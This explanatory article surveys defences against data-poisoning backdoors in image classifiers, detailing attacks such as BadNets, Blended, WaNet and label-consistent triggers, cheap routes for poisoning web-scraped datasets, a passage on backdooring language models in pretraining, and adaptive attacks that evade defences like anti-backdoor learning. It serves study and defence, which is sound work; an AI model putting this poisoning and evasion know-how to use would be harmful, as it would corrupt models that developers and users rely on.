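# Training models on untrusted data without implanting backdoors

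## Training on data that someone may have poisoned

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary photographs correctly but assigns any photograph containing the trigger to a class the attacker chose, called the target class. An attacker can implant a backdoor by adding or altering a small share of the training examples, without access to the model or the training code. Anyone who trains on scraped, purchased or crowdsourced data runs this risk. Researchers have designed training procedures to keep a model from learning a backdoor when some of the data is poisoned. They developed most of these procedures between 2020 and 2023 on small image datasets, usually CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten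 classes such as ships, frogs and cats.

### How data alone implants a backdoor

Suppose an attacker can alter 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set (this percentage is called the poisoning rate). The attacker picks 2,500 images at random, overwrites a 2-by-2 square of pixels in the upper left corner of each, and changes each label to "cat". About 250 of these images already show cats, so the training set now contains about 2,250 mislabeled pictures of ships, frogs and so on with the patch in the corner. The victim downloads the data and trains as usual.

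Training adjusts the network's weights to lower its average loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the labels. A patched image of a ship labelled "cat" has a high loss as long as the network classifies it by the ship, and high-loss examples change the weights most. The network could memorise the 2,250 exceptions one by one, but linking the patch to "cat" lowers the loss on all of them at once, and networks often learn this link faster than the real classes. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of this attack on ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. The trained model classified 94.9% of ordinary test images correctly and assigned 100% of patched test images to the target class.

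Testing on held-out data does not reveal a backdoor, because held-out images don't contain the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) backdoored a handwritten-digit classifier in 90 different ways, and its error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above an honestly trained network's. They also backdoored a street-sign detector and found groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

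A 5% poisoning rate is convenient for experiments but far higher than an attacker needs. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry repeated the patch attack on CIFAR-10 and found that 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the training set, were enough (*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, 2019). Chen, Liu and colleagues added about 50 images to a face recognition training set of roughly 600,000, and the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time (*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, 2017). Their attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training set.

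### The attacks that defences are tested against

The patch attack is now called BadNets. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who outsources training to a dishonest contractor, but they implanted the backdoor by poisoning the training set, so anyone who can alter the data can do the same.

The Blended attack, from Chen and colleagues, replaces the patch with a faint overlay on the whole image. The poisoned image is $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda t$, where $x$ is the original, $t$ is the trigger image and $\lambda$ is commonly 0.1. On CIFAR-10 the overlay is usually a Hello Kitty cartoon.

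The input-aware attack, also called dynamic, gives every image its own trigger. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a generator network to draw a pattern for each picture, and penalised the classifier if a pattern made for one picture worked on another. A few months later they introduced WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), which bends the image with a small, smooth warp instead of adding a pattern. Human inspectors mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones, compared with at most 8.7% for patches, overlays and two other triggers.

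In the original versions of both attacks, the attacker controlled the training run as well as the data. Gao and colleagues turn them into data-only attacks by making the poisoned images in advance, and other tests of training-time defences do the same. A defence that stops "WaNet" in such a test has stopped the data-only version.

All four are normally dirty-label attacks, in which the poisoned examples carry a wrong label, and a person who looks at a frog labelled "cat" will notice. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, used it to score a CIFAR-10 training set with 100 poisoned images, and inspected the 300 images with the highest loss. About 20 of those were poisoned. That is more than enough to alert a defender, but deleting only those 20 would leave about 80, roughly as many as the attack needs.

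A clean-label attack leaves every label correct. In the running example, the attacker would put the patch only on real cats, but this alone mostly fails. Turner and colleagues patched up to a quarter of a class, 1,250 images, and the backdoor worked more than half the time for only one of the ten possible target classes. The network can recognise a cat by its features, so it gains little from using the patch. Their label-consistent attack therefore makes the cats harder to recognise before adding the patch. It shifts the pixels slightly in whatever direction most raises the loss of a separately trained model. A person still sees a cat, but the network being trained relies on the patch. With 75 such images, the backdoor worked more than half the time for half of the classes. The loss on these images without their patches stayed high throughout training, which supports the explanation that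 the network was relying on the patch.

### How poison gets into scraped data

Experiments start from a dataset that is already poisoned. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways an outsider could poison a dataset. The outsider could leave corrupted material on the web for crawlers to collect, or send it directly to a service that learns from its users, such as a spam filter.

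*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calculates the cost of poisoning training data through the web. Many image-text datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset later. The researchers call this split-view poisoning. By their calculation, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, and $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets. The buyer can't change the captions but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

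Their other method, frontrunning, targets datasets built from periodic snapshots. Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten image datasets adopted cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader check that an image is the one originally indexed. This check also fails when an image has been changed harmlessly, such as by resizing, and it doesn't protect against material that was already malicious when the curator collected it.

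*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) concludes that outsiders can get poison into training data through comment sections. It reports a scan of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that language-model developers draw on. The scan detected comments on 3.4% of the pages. Advertisements were not a workable route, and only some kinds of poison survived when a language model rewrote the text into synthetic training data. The 3.4% measures where an attacker might write, so the share of poison that reaches a trained model would be much smaller. However, about 250 poisoned documents have been enough to backdoor a language model in pretraining.

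In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, but people have since openly attempted one. In January 2026 Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed corrupted code to AI companies' crawlers. It aims to make models worse in general, without a trigger, but an attacker could use the same method to plant a backdoor.

### What the defender controls and does not know

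*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard setting. The attacker may change the training set in any way but cannot touch the architecture, the loss function or the training run. The defender fully controls all three, and may drop labels, distort images, train twice or throw data away. Some methods also require a seed set, which is a few examples known to be clean. Gao and colleagues use ten per class, or 100 images for CIFAR-10.

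The defender does not know the trigger, the target class, the poisoning rate, or whether the data is poisoned at all. The defence therefore has to run on clean datasets too, so any loss of accuracy applies even when there is no poison. Settings such as "isolate the most suspicious 1%" are guesses. Without the trigger, the defender cannot measure whether the model learned the backdoor, and so cannot tune the defence against it. Published comparisons often do not reflect this limit. Huang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both searched over settings for several rival methods and reported the best result for each attack, so those figures are better than a real user should expect.

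*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes users who adopt someone else's dataset from users who hand over training to an outside platform or download a trained model. Only users who adopt a dataset can intervene during training, and they can still repair the model afterwards. The others have to repair the weights or filter the inputs, and weight repair usually requires clean data. Gao and colleagues tested two repair methods on six attacks, using 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then retrains briefly; on average the backdoor still worked 75.8% of the time. Neural attention distillation, which trains the backdoored model to imitate a version fine-tuned on clean data, cut that to 5.3%, but accuracy fell from 94.2% to 83.5%.

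### Measuring success

Evaluations of a defence report two numbers. Write $C$ for the trained classifier, $G$ for the function that adds the trigger, and $y_t$ for the target class. Over test examples $(x, y)$,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\left[\,C(G(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\,\right]$$

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\left[\,C(x) = y\,\right]$$

In the running example, the evaluator patches the 9,000 test images that are not cats and counts how many the model calls cats. Real cats stay out of the count because "cat" is the right answer for them. Without a defence, Gao and colleagues measured the following on CIFAR-10:

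| Attack | Labels | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | dirty | 2,500 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Blended | dirty | 2,500 | 94.1% | 98.3% |
| WaNet | dirty | 2,500 | 93.6% | 99.9% |
| Input-aware | dirty | 2,500 | 94.2% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | clean | 1,250 | 94.4% | 99.9% |

Attack success rate and clean accuracy mean little on their own. A model that answers "ship" to everything has an attack success rate of zero and a clean accuracy of 10%. Real defences can come close to this. Huang and colleagues used DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence and adds noise, to train a network on data with a label-consistent backdoor. The attack success rate was only 7.97%, but clean accuracy was 44.28%. Even without a backdoor, a model that is wrong 56% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes would call about 6% of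 non-cats "cat", so ordinary errors could account for most of the 7.97%.

When Gao and colleagues ran DP-SGD against the input-aware attack, the model reached 85.9% accuracy and the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. Against the other five attacks they tested, accuracy stayed near 56%, and the attacks succeeded between 7.6% and 59.2% of the time. A low attack success rate is evidence of a good defence only when clean accuracy is close to that of an undefended model.

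### Splitting the data into two pools

Gao and colleagues describe training-time defences using a common scheme. The defender splits the data into a clean pool, whose labels are used in training, and a suspect pool containing the rest. Methods differ in how they make the first split, whether they revise it during training, and what they do with the suspect pool.

For the suspect pool, the defender can discard it, unlearn it (raise the model's loss on those examples on purpose), or keep the images and ignore their labels. A patched ship without its false label is still a usable picture of a ship. Methods that keep the images minimise

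$$\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{clean}} L_s(x,y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{suspect}} L_u(x)$$

where $L_s$ is the ordinary loss on labelled examples, $L_u$ is a loss computed from the images alone, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Putting a poisoned image in the clean pool is worse than putting a clean image in the suspect pool, because the first mistake helps implant the backdoor while the second only loses a label and a little accuracy. If 75 poisoned images are enough to implant the backdoor, a split that catches 97% of the 2,500 can still fail. This is the argument for revising the pools during training, since a fixed split keeps its early errors.

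Anti-backdoor learning fits the scheme. It quickly splits the data by loss early in training, keeps that split fixed, and then applies unlearning. Huang and colleagues' decoupling-based defence first learns features from the images without labels, which is slow, and then keeps revising its pools. Gao and colleagues' own method starts from the seed set and also revises its pools. Methods that treat poisoned labels as noisy labels also fit if they sort examples by how much to trust the label.

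Other defences treat every example the same way, without deciding which are poisoned. Strong augmentation changes the inputs by cropping, mixing or covering parts of the images to try to break the trigger. DP-SGD changes the gradients by clipping each example's contribution and adding noise. Adversarial training changes the objective, so that the model minimises its loss on the hardest nearby version of each input. These methods cannot missort an example, but 47,500 of the 50,000 images they treat are clean.

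## Isolating and unlearning examples the model learns too fast

A defence that splits the data needs a measurable difference between poisoned and clean examples. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) uses the speed at which a network learns each example. The method needs no seed set and adds little to the training time. It lets the network learn the backdoor, uses the loss to pick out a few hundred poisoned examples, and then raises the loss on those examples until the trigger stops working.

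### The early drop in loss

Li and colleagues made nine versions of CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the data poisoned by a different attack, and trained a small convolutional network, WideResNet-16-1, on each version. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they recorded the average loss on poisoned and clean examples separately. The loss on poisoned examples fell much faster under all nine attacks. Under six of them, it was almost zero after two epochs, while the loss on clean examples was still declining steadily.

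Two of the other three attacks slowed the drop in loss by targeting the network's internal features. Feature collision alters an image so that the network represents it much like a different image, and the latent backdoor attack ties the trigger to the features of the target class. The remaining exception was SIG, a clean-label attack that overlays faint stripes. In general, the more reliably an attack worked, the faster its loss fell. Raising the poisoning rate of BadNets from 1% to 5% and 10% also sped up the drop.

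Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily stop the model from learning poisoned examples quickly, because with a trigger that is harder to learn, the attack would work less often or need more poisoned examples.

The obvious defence, deleting the examples with the lowest loss after a few epochs, works badly. Poisoned examples have a low loss on average, but some still have a high loss and would be missed, and some attacks need only 50 or 100 examples to succeed. Waiting longer does not help, because by about epoch 20 many clean examples have a low loss too. When Li and colleagues trained normally for 20 epochs on data with 10% BadNets poison and took the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, only 26% of those were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice.

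### Stage one: holding clean examples at a threshold

The first stage of anti-backdoor learning widens the gap by changing the loss. If $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on one example and $\gamma$ is a threshold, training minimises the average of

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell$$

While an example's loss is above $\gamma$, the sign is $+1$ and the network learns the example as usual. Once the loss falls below $\gamma$, the sign becomes $-1$ and training pushes the loss back up. Li and colleagues call this local gradient ascent, because it raises the loss only near a fixed value. They set $\gamma = 0.5$. The ordinary loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the example's label, so this threshold corresponds to a probability of about 61%.

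The loss on a typical clean example falls to the threshold and then stays near it. The loss on poisoned examples falls past the threshold, which Li and colleagues attribute to how quickly it drops. The shape of the loss function probably helps, because the push that raises an example's loss again is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the example's label. That factor is 0.39 at the threshold but only 0.01 once the network is 99% sure of the label, so an example that quickly reaches a loss near zero is pushed back only weakly.

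After 20 epochs the defender ranks all the examples by loss and isolates those with the lowest. Li and colleagues isolate 1% of the examples, a share called the isolation rate. Against BadNets at 10% poisoning, every isolated example was poisoned on all three datasets they tried, at thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. With ordinary training, 26% of the isolated examples were poisoned on CIFAR-10, 89% on GTSRB (a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes) and 21% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. A higher threshold separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones more widely but made training less stable.

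### Stage two: raising the loss on the isolated examples

The second stage lowers the average loss on the clean pool $D_c$ and raises it on the isolated suspect pool $D_s$, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell(x,y)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_s} \ell(x,y)$$

This is global gradient ascent: the loss on the isolated examples can rise without limit.

The method has two stages on paper, with a switch at epoch 20 of 100. In their experiments, Li and colleagues also trained normally for 60 epochs between the two. On CIFAR-10 the full procedure is:

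1. For epochs 1 to 20, train on all the data with the modified loss, a learning rate of 0.1 and no data augmentation. Then isolate the 500 images with the lowest loss.
2. For epochs 21 to 80, train normally on all 50,000 images, including the isolated ones, with random crops, flips and small cut-out squares. This recovers the clean accuracy that the first stage held back.
3. For epochs 81 to 100, minimise the two-part loss above, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and no augmentation.

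The network has learned the backdoor by epoch 80. Anyone who stops the run early, or deploys a checkpoint saved before the last stage, gets a backdoored model.

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 5,000 of the 50,000 images. Even if the isolation works perfectly, the suspect pool holds only 500 of them. The other 4,500 remain in the clean pool and make up about 9% of it, so a model trained from scratch on that pool would learn the backdoor. Unlearning can still work because all 5,000 images pair the same trigger with the same target class, and raising the loss on 500 of them weakens that link for the rest.

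The formula averages each group separately, which also gives each isolated image more weight. The 500 isolated images have a combined weight of 1, while the 4,500 poisoned images left in the clean pool have a combined weight of 4,500/49,500, or about 0.09. Training therefore pushes against the trigger about eleven times as strongly as it pushes for it. The ratio drops to about two if half the dataset is poisoned, and to about 1.4 if 70% is.

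### Results

Li and colleagues tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data poisoned. Anti-backdoor learning cut the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%. On GTSRB it cut the average over five attacks from 99.38% to 7.27%, and on the ImageNet subset it cut the average over four attacks from 99.63% to 6.00%. Neural attention distillation, which used a known clean set containing 5% of the data, left an average attack success rate of 20.40% on CIFAR-10.

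Three attacks account for most of the remaining 7.69%. Blended still succeeded 16.23% of the time, the dynamic (input-aware) attack 18.46%, and the composite attack, whose trigger combines features of ordinary classes, 29.81%. The other seven were all below 6%. Blended had the highest success rate on the other two datasets, at 24.59% and 21.42%. Li and colleagues suspect that Blended's faint overlay is harder to isolate and unlearn because it resembles patterns found in ordinary images.

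They then kept the isolation rate at 1% and varied the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate after the defence. The Trojan attack uses a patch designed to activate particular neurons.

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.01% | 3.04% | 4.98% | 5.02% |
| Trojan | 3.16% | 3.81% | 16.11% | 29.29% |
| Blended | 8.58% | 16.23% | 27.28% | 62.28% |
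| Dynamic | 13.36% | 18.46% | 25.74% | 69.36% |

The defence weakens as the poisoned images left in the clean pool have more influence on training, although its performance against BadNets barely changes. At 50% poisoning, it also lowered clean accuracy by two to five percentage points. Few people would knowingly train on such data, so these tests are mainly useful for showing how much poisoned data 500 correctly isolated images can counteract.

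Li and colleagues also isolated 1% of a BadNets-poisoned dataset and tried ten other ways of using the isolated images. They added noise to them, changed their labels, fine-tuned the model on the remaining data, and retrained from scratch without them. The attack success rate stayed above 99.9% in every case, compared with 3.04% for gradient ascent. When they isolated 20% of the data instead, retraining from scratch on the rest lowered the rate to 11.21%. Discarding the isolated images is a reasonable defence only if they include nearly all the poisoned ones, whereas unlearning can work with a small sample.

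### Accuracy and training time

On clean data the method isolates 500 good images and then unlearns them. Li and colleagues measured the resulting clean accuracy:

| Dataset, with no poison | Ordinary training | Anti-backdoor learning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.12% | 88.41% |
| GTSRB | 97.87% | 96.41% |
| ImageNet subset | 89.93% | 88.31% |

On poisoned CIFAR-10, the defended models averaged 84.76% accuracy and the undefended ones 83.55%. This does not show that the defence improves accuracy, because the researchers used augmentation, which can weaken a backdoor, in the middle 60 epochs of the defence but not when training the undefended models.

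The isolation step took about 230 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a tenth of the 40 minutes needed for 100 ordinary epochs.

### How the method fails

The most damaging failure is isolating clean examples, because the last stage then makes the model worse at its real task without removing the backdoor. This happens when the network learns the trigger slowly, so that easy clean images have the lowest losses at epoch 20. In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran anti-backdoor learning with the same settings on several datasets at 5% poisoning. Against the Blended attack, it left an attack success rate of 1.21% on CIFAR-100 but 79.22% on Imagenette, a ten-class set of 9,469 larger photographs, where accuracy also fell from 96.60% to 62.60%. Pu and colleagues attribute such differences to how quickly a network learns the trigger on each dataset.

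The threshold has a similar problem. Li and colleagues found that it hardly affected isolation on BadNets data. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) tested more attacks and found that the best value varied. If the threshold is too small, the backdoor survives, and if it is too large, the network learns clean examples poorly. Even with the best of six values for each attack, WaNet succeeded 55.81% of the time on a ResNet-18.

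An attacker can also make the trigger harder to learn. In 2021 Li and colleagues noted that an attack might deliberately keep its loss high, but they knew of no way to do this without controlling the training run. Wang, Tian and colleagues did it by changing only the data in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025). Their attack uses one trigger but several target classes, so the network might classify a patched ship as a "cat" and a patched frog as a "truck". The network has to recognise both the patch and the original object, which may be no easier than the ordinary task. The attack also breaks the assumption that the trigger leads to a single class.

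Such backdoors used to be unreliable. Wang and colleagues made them work better by grouping similar classes together and giving each group a target class that looks very different. With ten target classes and 0.6% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, their attack still succeeded 61.7% of the time after anti-backdoor learning, compared with 44.1% for an attack that mapped each class to the next one. With two target classes, the rates were 77.1% and 68.5%, respectively. At 0.2% poisoning, the defence kept the success rate of every version of the attack below 4%. One possible reason is that the suspect pool had room for all the poisoned images, since 0.2% is only 100 images.

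When an attacker poisons very few images, the defense can unlearn many clean ones. Turner and colleagues' patch attack needed only 75 poisoned images. If the defender isolates 500, at least 425 of them are clean, and the last stage unlearns those too. The same thing happens if the isolation rate is too high. Li and colleagues tried rates from 1% to 20% and found that higher rates reduced attack success further but also lowered clean accuracy more. Rates below 5% worked reasonably well against their six main attacks.

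The defender can check for some of these failures without knowing the trigger:

- **The labels of the isolated images.** A single-target attack gives all its poisoned examples the same label. If the isolated images are spread over many classes, then the data is clean, the isolation has failed, or the attack has several targets. A single shared label is weaker evidence, because one class may simply be easier than the others.
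- **The images themselves.** A person can look through 500 images for a repeated patch or for wrong labels. Faint overlays and small warps are easy to miss.
- **The losses at epoch 20.** Successful isolation leaves a group of examples near zero, well separated from those hovering around the threshold. A continuous spread suggests that the cut-off is arbitrary.
- **Accuracy during the last stage.** A sharp fall on held-out data means that the unlearning is damaging ordinary features, either because the isolated images are clean or because the stage has run too long.

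None of these checks can show that a model is free of a backdoor. They can find correctly labelled images from several classes and no clear gap in the losses whether the dataset is clean or contains a trigger that the model learns slowly.

### Variants that isolate more of the poison

Most later variants try to find nearly all the poisoned examples instead of a small sample. Several still start from the loss.

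Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, train with the same modified loss, then take the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as suspects and the 20% with the highest loss as a clean sample. Methods for noisy labels instead treat low loss as a sign of a correct label. They then find channels (groups of neurons that respond to the same feature) where the suspects' activations are unusually high compared with the clean sample. They score each training example by its total activation in those channels and split the dataset into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. The low-scoring group joins the clean sample, which gives a better estimate of normal activations, and the process repeats for eight rounds.

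At 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, this method found 99.95% of the poisoned examples on average and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones. Isolation by loss alone found 90.64% and wrongly flagged 1.07%. In one test, repeated rounds cut the Blended attack's success rate from 98.73% after one round to 50.46% after two and 0.72% after three. Even when 80% of the initial suspects were clean, the method found at least 99.7% of the poisoned examples in five attacks.

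Chen and colleagues also changed the unlearning step. They raise the loss on a suspected example only while the model still predicts its dataset label. On the same isolated examples, the original unlearning removed the backdoor but sharply reduced clean accuracy, while the selective version kept accuracy high. Anyone using anti-backdoor learning could adopt this change without the rest of the method. The full method takes more compute, since its preliminary stage alone runs for 200 epochs. Chen and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the dataset contains poison. On clean data, the grouping step would still produce a suspect group.

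Mellivora Capensis unlearns the clean examples instead of the poisoned ones. Pu and colleagues paste a small, deliberately disruptive patch at a random place in each training image and measure how much the backdoored model's prediction changes. Predictions for poisoned images tend to stay the same, because the trigger still determines them. The method treats the images whose predictions change most as clean, unlearns them, trains further on the rest, and repeats. The resulting model responds to the trigger but has lost much of its ability to do the ordinary task. The defender puts every training image that this model misclassifies into the clean pool and trains a new model on that pool.

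In tests on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, the average attack success rate over five attacks was 0.53%, and accuracy fell from 87.12% to 85.14%. On clean data, accuracy fell from 87.86% to 86.04%. It fell much further on Imagenette, from an average of 94.14% to 70.20%. Many of the reported attack success rates are exactly 0.00%, although a model with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should misclassify about 1.6% of other images as the target class through ordinary mistakes. Perhaps the method also discards many genuine images of the target class, so the final model rarely predicts it.

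Zhao and Wressnegger encountered this problem in HARVEY, which also trains a model to recognise the backdoor, and added a step to correct it. HARVEY works as follows:

1. Train normally for 20 epochs and put the half of the dataset with the lowest loss in the suspect pool.
2. Train a new model on the suspects for ten epochs, using the loss from stage one of anti-backdoor learning with a threshold of 0.01. Then spend one epoch raising the loss on the presumed clean images.
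3. Split the whole dataset again. An image is a suspect if the new model gives its label a probability above one half. Take the half of the suspects with the lowest loss, add a few images from any missing classes, and return to step 2. Do this for 20 rounds.
4. Use the model saved after the first round to recover genuine target-class images from the suspect pool. By the last round, the model links the target class so strongly to the trigger that it flags most of these images as well.
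5. Discard the remaining suspects and train a final model from scratch.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested their method against six attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, most of them at 10% poisoning. The average attack success rate was 0.85%, about what ordinary mistakes would produce, and average accuracy was 93.56%, compared with 93.73% without a defence. WaNet's poisoned images were the hardest to isolate. About 73 of the 5,000 stayed in the clean pool, but the attack succeeded only 1.22% of the time. Against BadNets, the method found every poisoned image but also discarded about 4,000 clean ones, which reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10 without poisoning, the method reduced accuracy by 0.08 points. The procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training and 0.56 for anti-backdoor learning.

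HARVEY is also sensitive to its settings. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.02 made it missort poisoned images from the dynamic attack and WaNet, and a slightly stronger unlearning step either reduced accuracy or made it separate poisoned from clean images poorly.

Zhao and Wressnegger also designed an adaptive attack, which fills part of the dataset with copies of one clean image so that HARVEY isolates those instead of the poison. Under this attack, no backdoor succeeded more than 2.57% of the time, but accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, partly because the copies replaced useful images. All of these attacks had a single target class. The multi-target attack of Wang and colleagues would be a harder test, because HARVEY relies on the network learning the trigger quickly in step 1.

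*Mind Control through Causal Inference* (2025) uses a causal model to separate the effect of the trigger from that of the true class. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists it among the extensions of anti-backdoor learning. E2ABL (2024) applies anti-backdoor learning to the classification of time series, such as sensor readings, but according to *TimeGuard* (2026), it does not explicitly account for the order of the readings. *TimeGuard* also describes defences for models that forecast future values as largely unexplored, and proposes one that works during training.

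## Learning features without labels, then fitting the classifier

The decoupling defence of Huang and colleagues tries to keep the network from learning the backdoor, whereas anti-backdoor learning lets the network learn it and then tries to remove it. Most of the network trains without labels, so it cannot link a trigger patch to the label "cat" while its features are forming. The method needs no seed set and has only one important setting, but it takes several times as long as ordinary training.

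### The procedure

A classifier such as ResNet-18 has two parts. The feature extractor, which contains all the convolutional layers, turns an image into a list of 512 numbers called features. A final layer turns those features into a score for each class. On CIFAR-10 the procedure is:

1. Remove all the labels and train the feature extractor for 100 epochs with SimCLR, a self-supervised method.
2. Freeze the extractor, restore the labels, and train only the final layer on all 50,000 images for 10 epochs. The loss is symmetric cross-entropy, which researchers designed for noisy labels.
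3. Rank the images by loss. The 25,000 with the lowest loss keep their labels and form the clean pool. The rest lose their labels and form the suspect pool.
4. Unfreeze the extractor and fine-tune the whole network for 190 epochs with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method (one that learns from labelled and unlabelled examples together). Repeat the ranking after every epoch, so that images can move between the pools.

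SimCLR takes a batch of images and makes two distorted copies of each, using random crops, flips, colour changes and blur. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ represent two copies of the same image, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. The loss falls when the two copies get similar representations and copies of other images get different ones. The formula contains no labels.

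In step 4, the network guesses a label for each suspect image and trains on blends of images from both pools.

### Why removing the labels helps

Huang and colleagues plotted the features of poisoned images in two dimensions. After ordinary training, the poisoned images formed their own cluster, but after SimCLR they lay near clean images of their true class, because a picture of a ship with a patch added still looks mostly like a ship. If that picture is falsely labelled a cat, the final layer in step 2 has to classify it as a cat while classifying images with similar features as ships, so its loss stays high.

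The label-consistent attack needs another explanation, because its poisoned images really do show cats. Huang and colleagues argue that the attack's pixel changes make these cats resemble various other classes to a network, which scatters them in feature space. Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024) found in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning* that such images lie outside the region that clean images occupy. On either account, they are far from ordinary cats, so the label "cat" fits them poorly.

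In the original tests, the ranking kept nearly all poisoned images out of the clean pool. Of the pool's 25,000 images, 8 were poisoned under BadNets, 6 under Blended, 38 under WaNet and 13 under the label-consistent attack. A random half of the data would have included about 1,250 poisoned images for each of the first three attacks and 625 for the last.

### What the augmentations contribute

Huang and colleagues also credit SimCLR's strong distortions, which they say damage the trigger so that the extractor cannot learn it. This effect is separate from that of removing the labels, which prevents false labels from influencing the features, whatever the trigger looks like. But the labels return in step 2, and the defence then depends on how much information about the trigger the features contain. If the features record the patch clearly, the final layer can link it to "cat".

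Distortions can keep a trigger patch out of the features by making it useless for matching two copies of the same image. A random crop often cuts a small corner patch out of one copy, so the extractor cannot rely on it. A Blended overlay or a WaNet warp covers the whole image, so part of it survives cropping. If traces remain in both copies, representing them may help the extractor match the pair.

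The published ablation compares SimCLR with a supervised extractor. Standard supervised training in these experiments used only random crops and flips, so both the labels and the distortions changed, and the ablation cannot separate their effects. Strong augmentation with the labels kept is not enough, at least in the form of CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another. When Gao and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, five of six attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time. This is only indirect evidence that removing the labels matters, because CutMix differs from SimCLR's distortions.

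### Results in the original tests

Huang and colleagues used the same settings for every attack. The poisoning rate was 5%, or 2.5% for the label-consistent attack. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

| Attack | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.92% | 92.41% | 100% | 0.96% |
| Blended | 94.14% | 92.18% | 98.25% | 1.73% |
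| WaNet | 94.29% | 91.20% | 98.64% | 0.39% |
| Label-consistent | 94.82% | 91.45% | 99.19% | 0.34% |

The label-consistent row is for the stronger of two levels of pixel change. At the weaker level, attack success fell to 0.01% but accuracy fell further, from 94.90% to 89.67%.

At 92.41% accuracy, ordinary mistakes alone would produce an attack success rate of about 0.84%, so the BadNets result shows little sign of a backdoor. The WaNet and label-consistent rates are lower than ordinary mistakes would produce. Perhaps the network predicts classes other than "cat" for most triggered images in step 4, and so learns to treat the trigger as weak evidence against "cat".

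On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, the defence cut the success rates of the BadNets, Blended and WaNet attacks to between 0.16% and 0.33% and changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less. It also withstood poisoning rates of up to 20% on CIFAR-10. Replacing SimCLR with MoCo-v2 or BYOL, two other self-supervised methods, made little difference. The share of images that keep their labels matters more. Keeping the labels on only 30% of images still gave fairly high accuracy, but keeping them on a very large share can let poisoned images into the clean pool and recreate the backdoor.

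### What each step contributes

Huang and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate. The full method's results are in the previous table for comparison.

| Version | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised extractor, other steps unchanged | 93.66% / 100% | 93.47% / 99.93% | 81.91% / 98.40% | 90.70% / 98.50% |
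| Steps 1 and 2 with ordinary cross-entropy | 82.25% / 5.20% | 81.85% / 12.19% | 80.29% / 9.48% | 82.08% / 5.87% |
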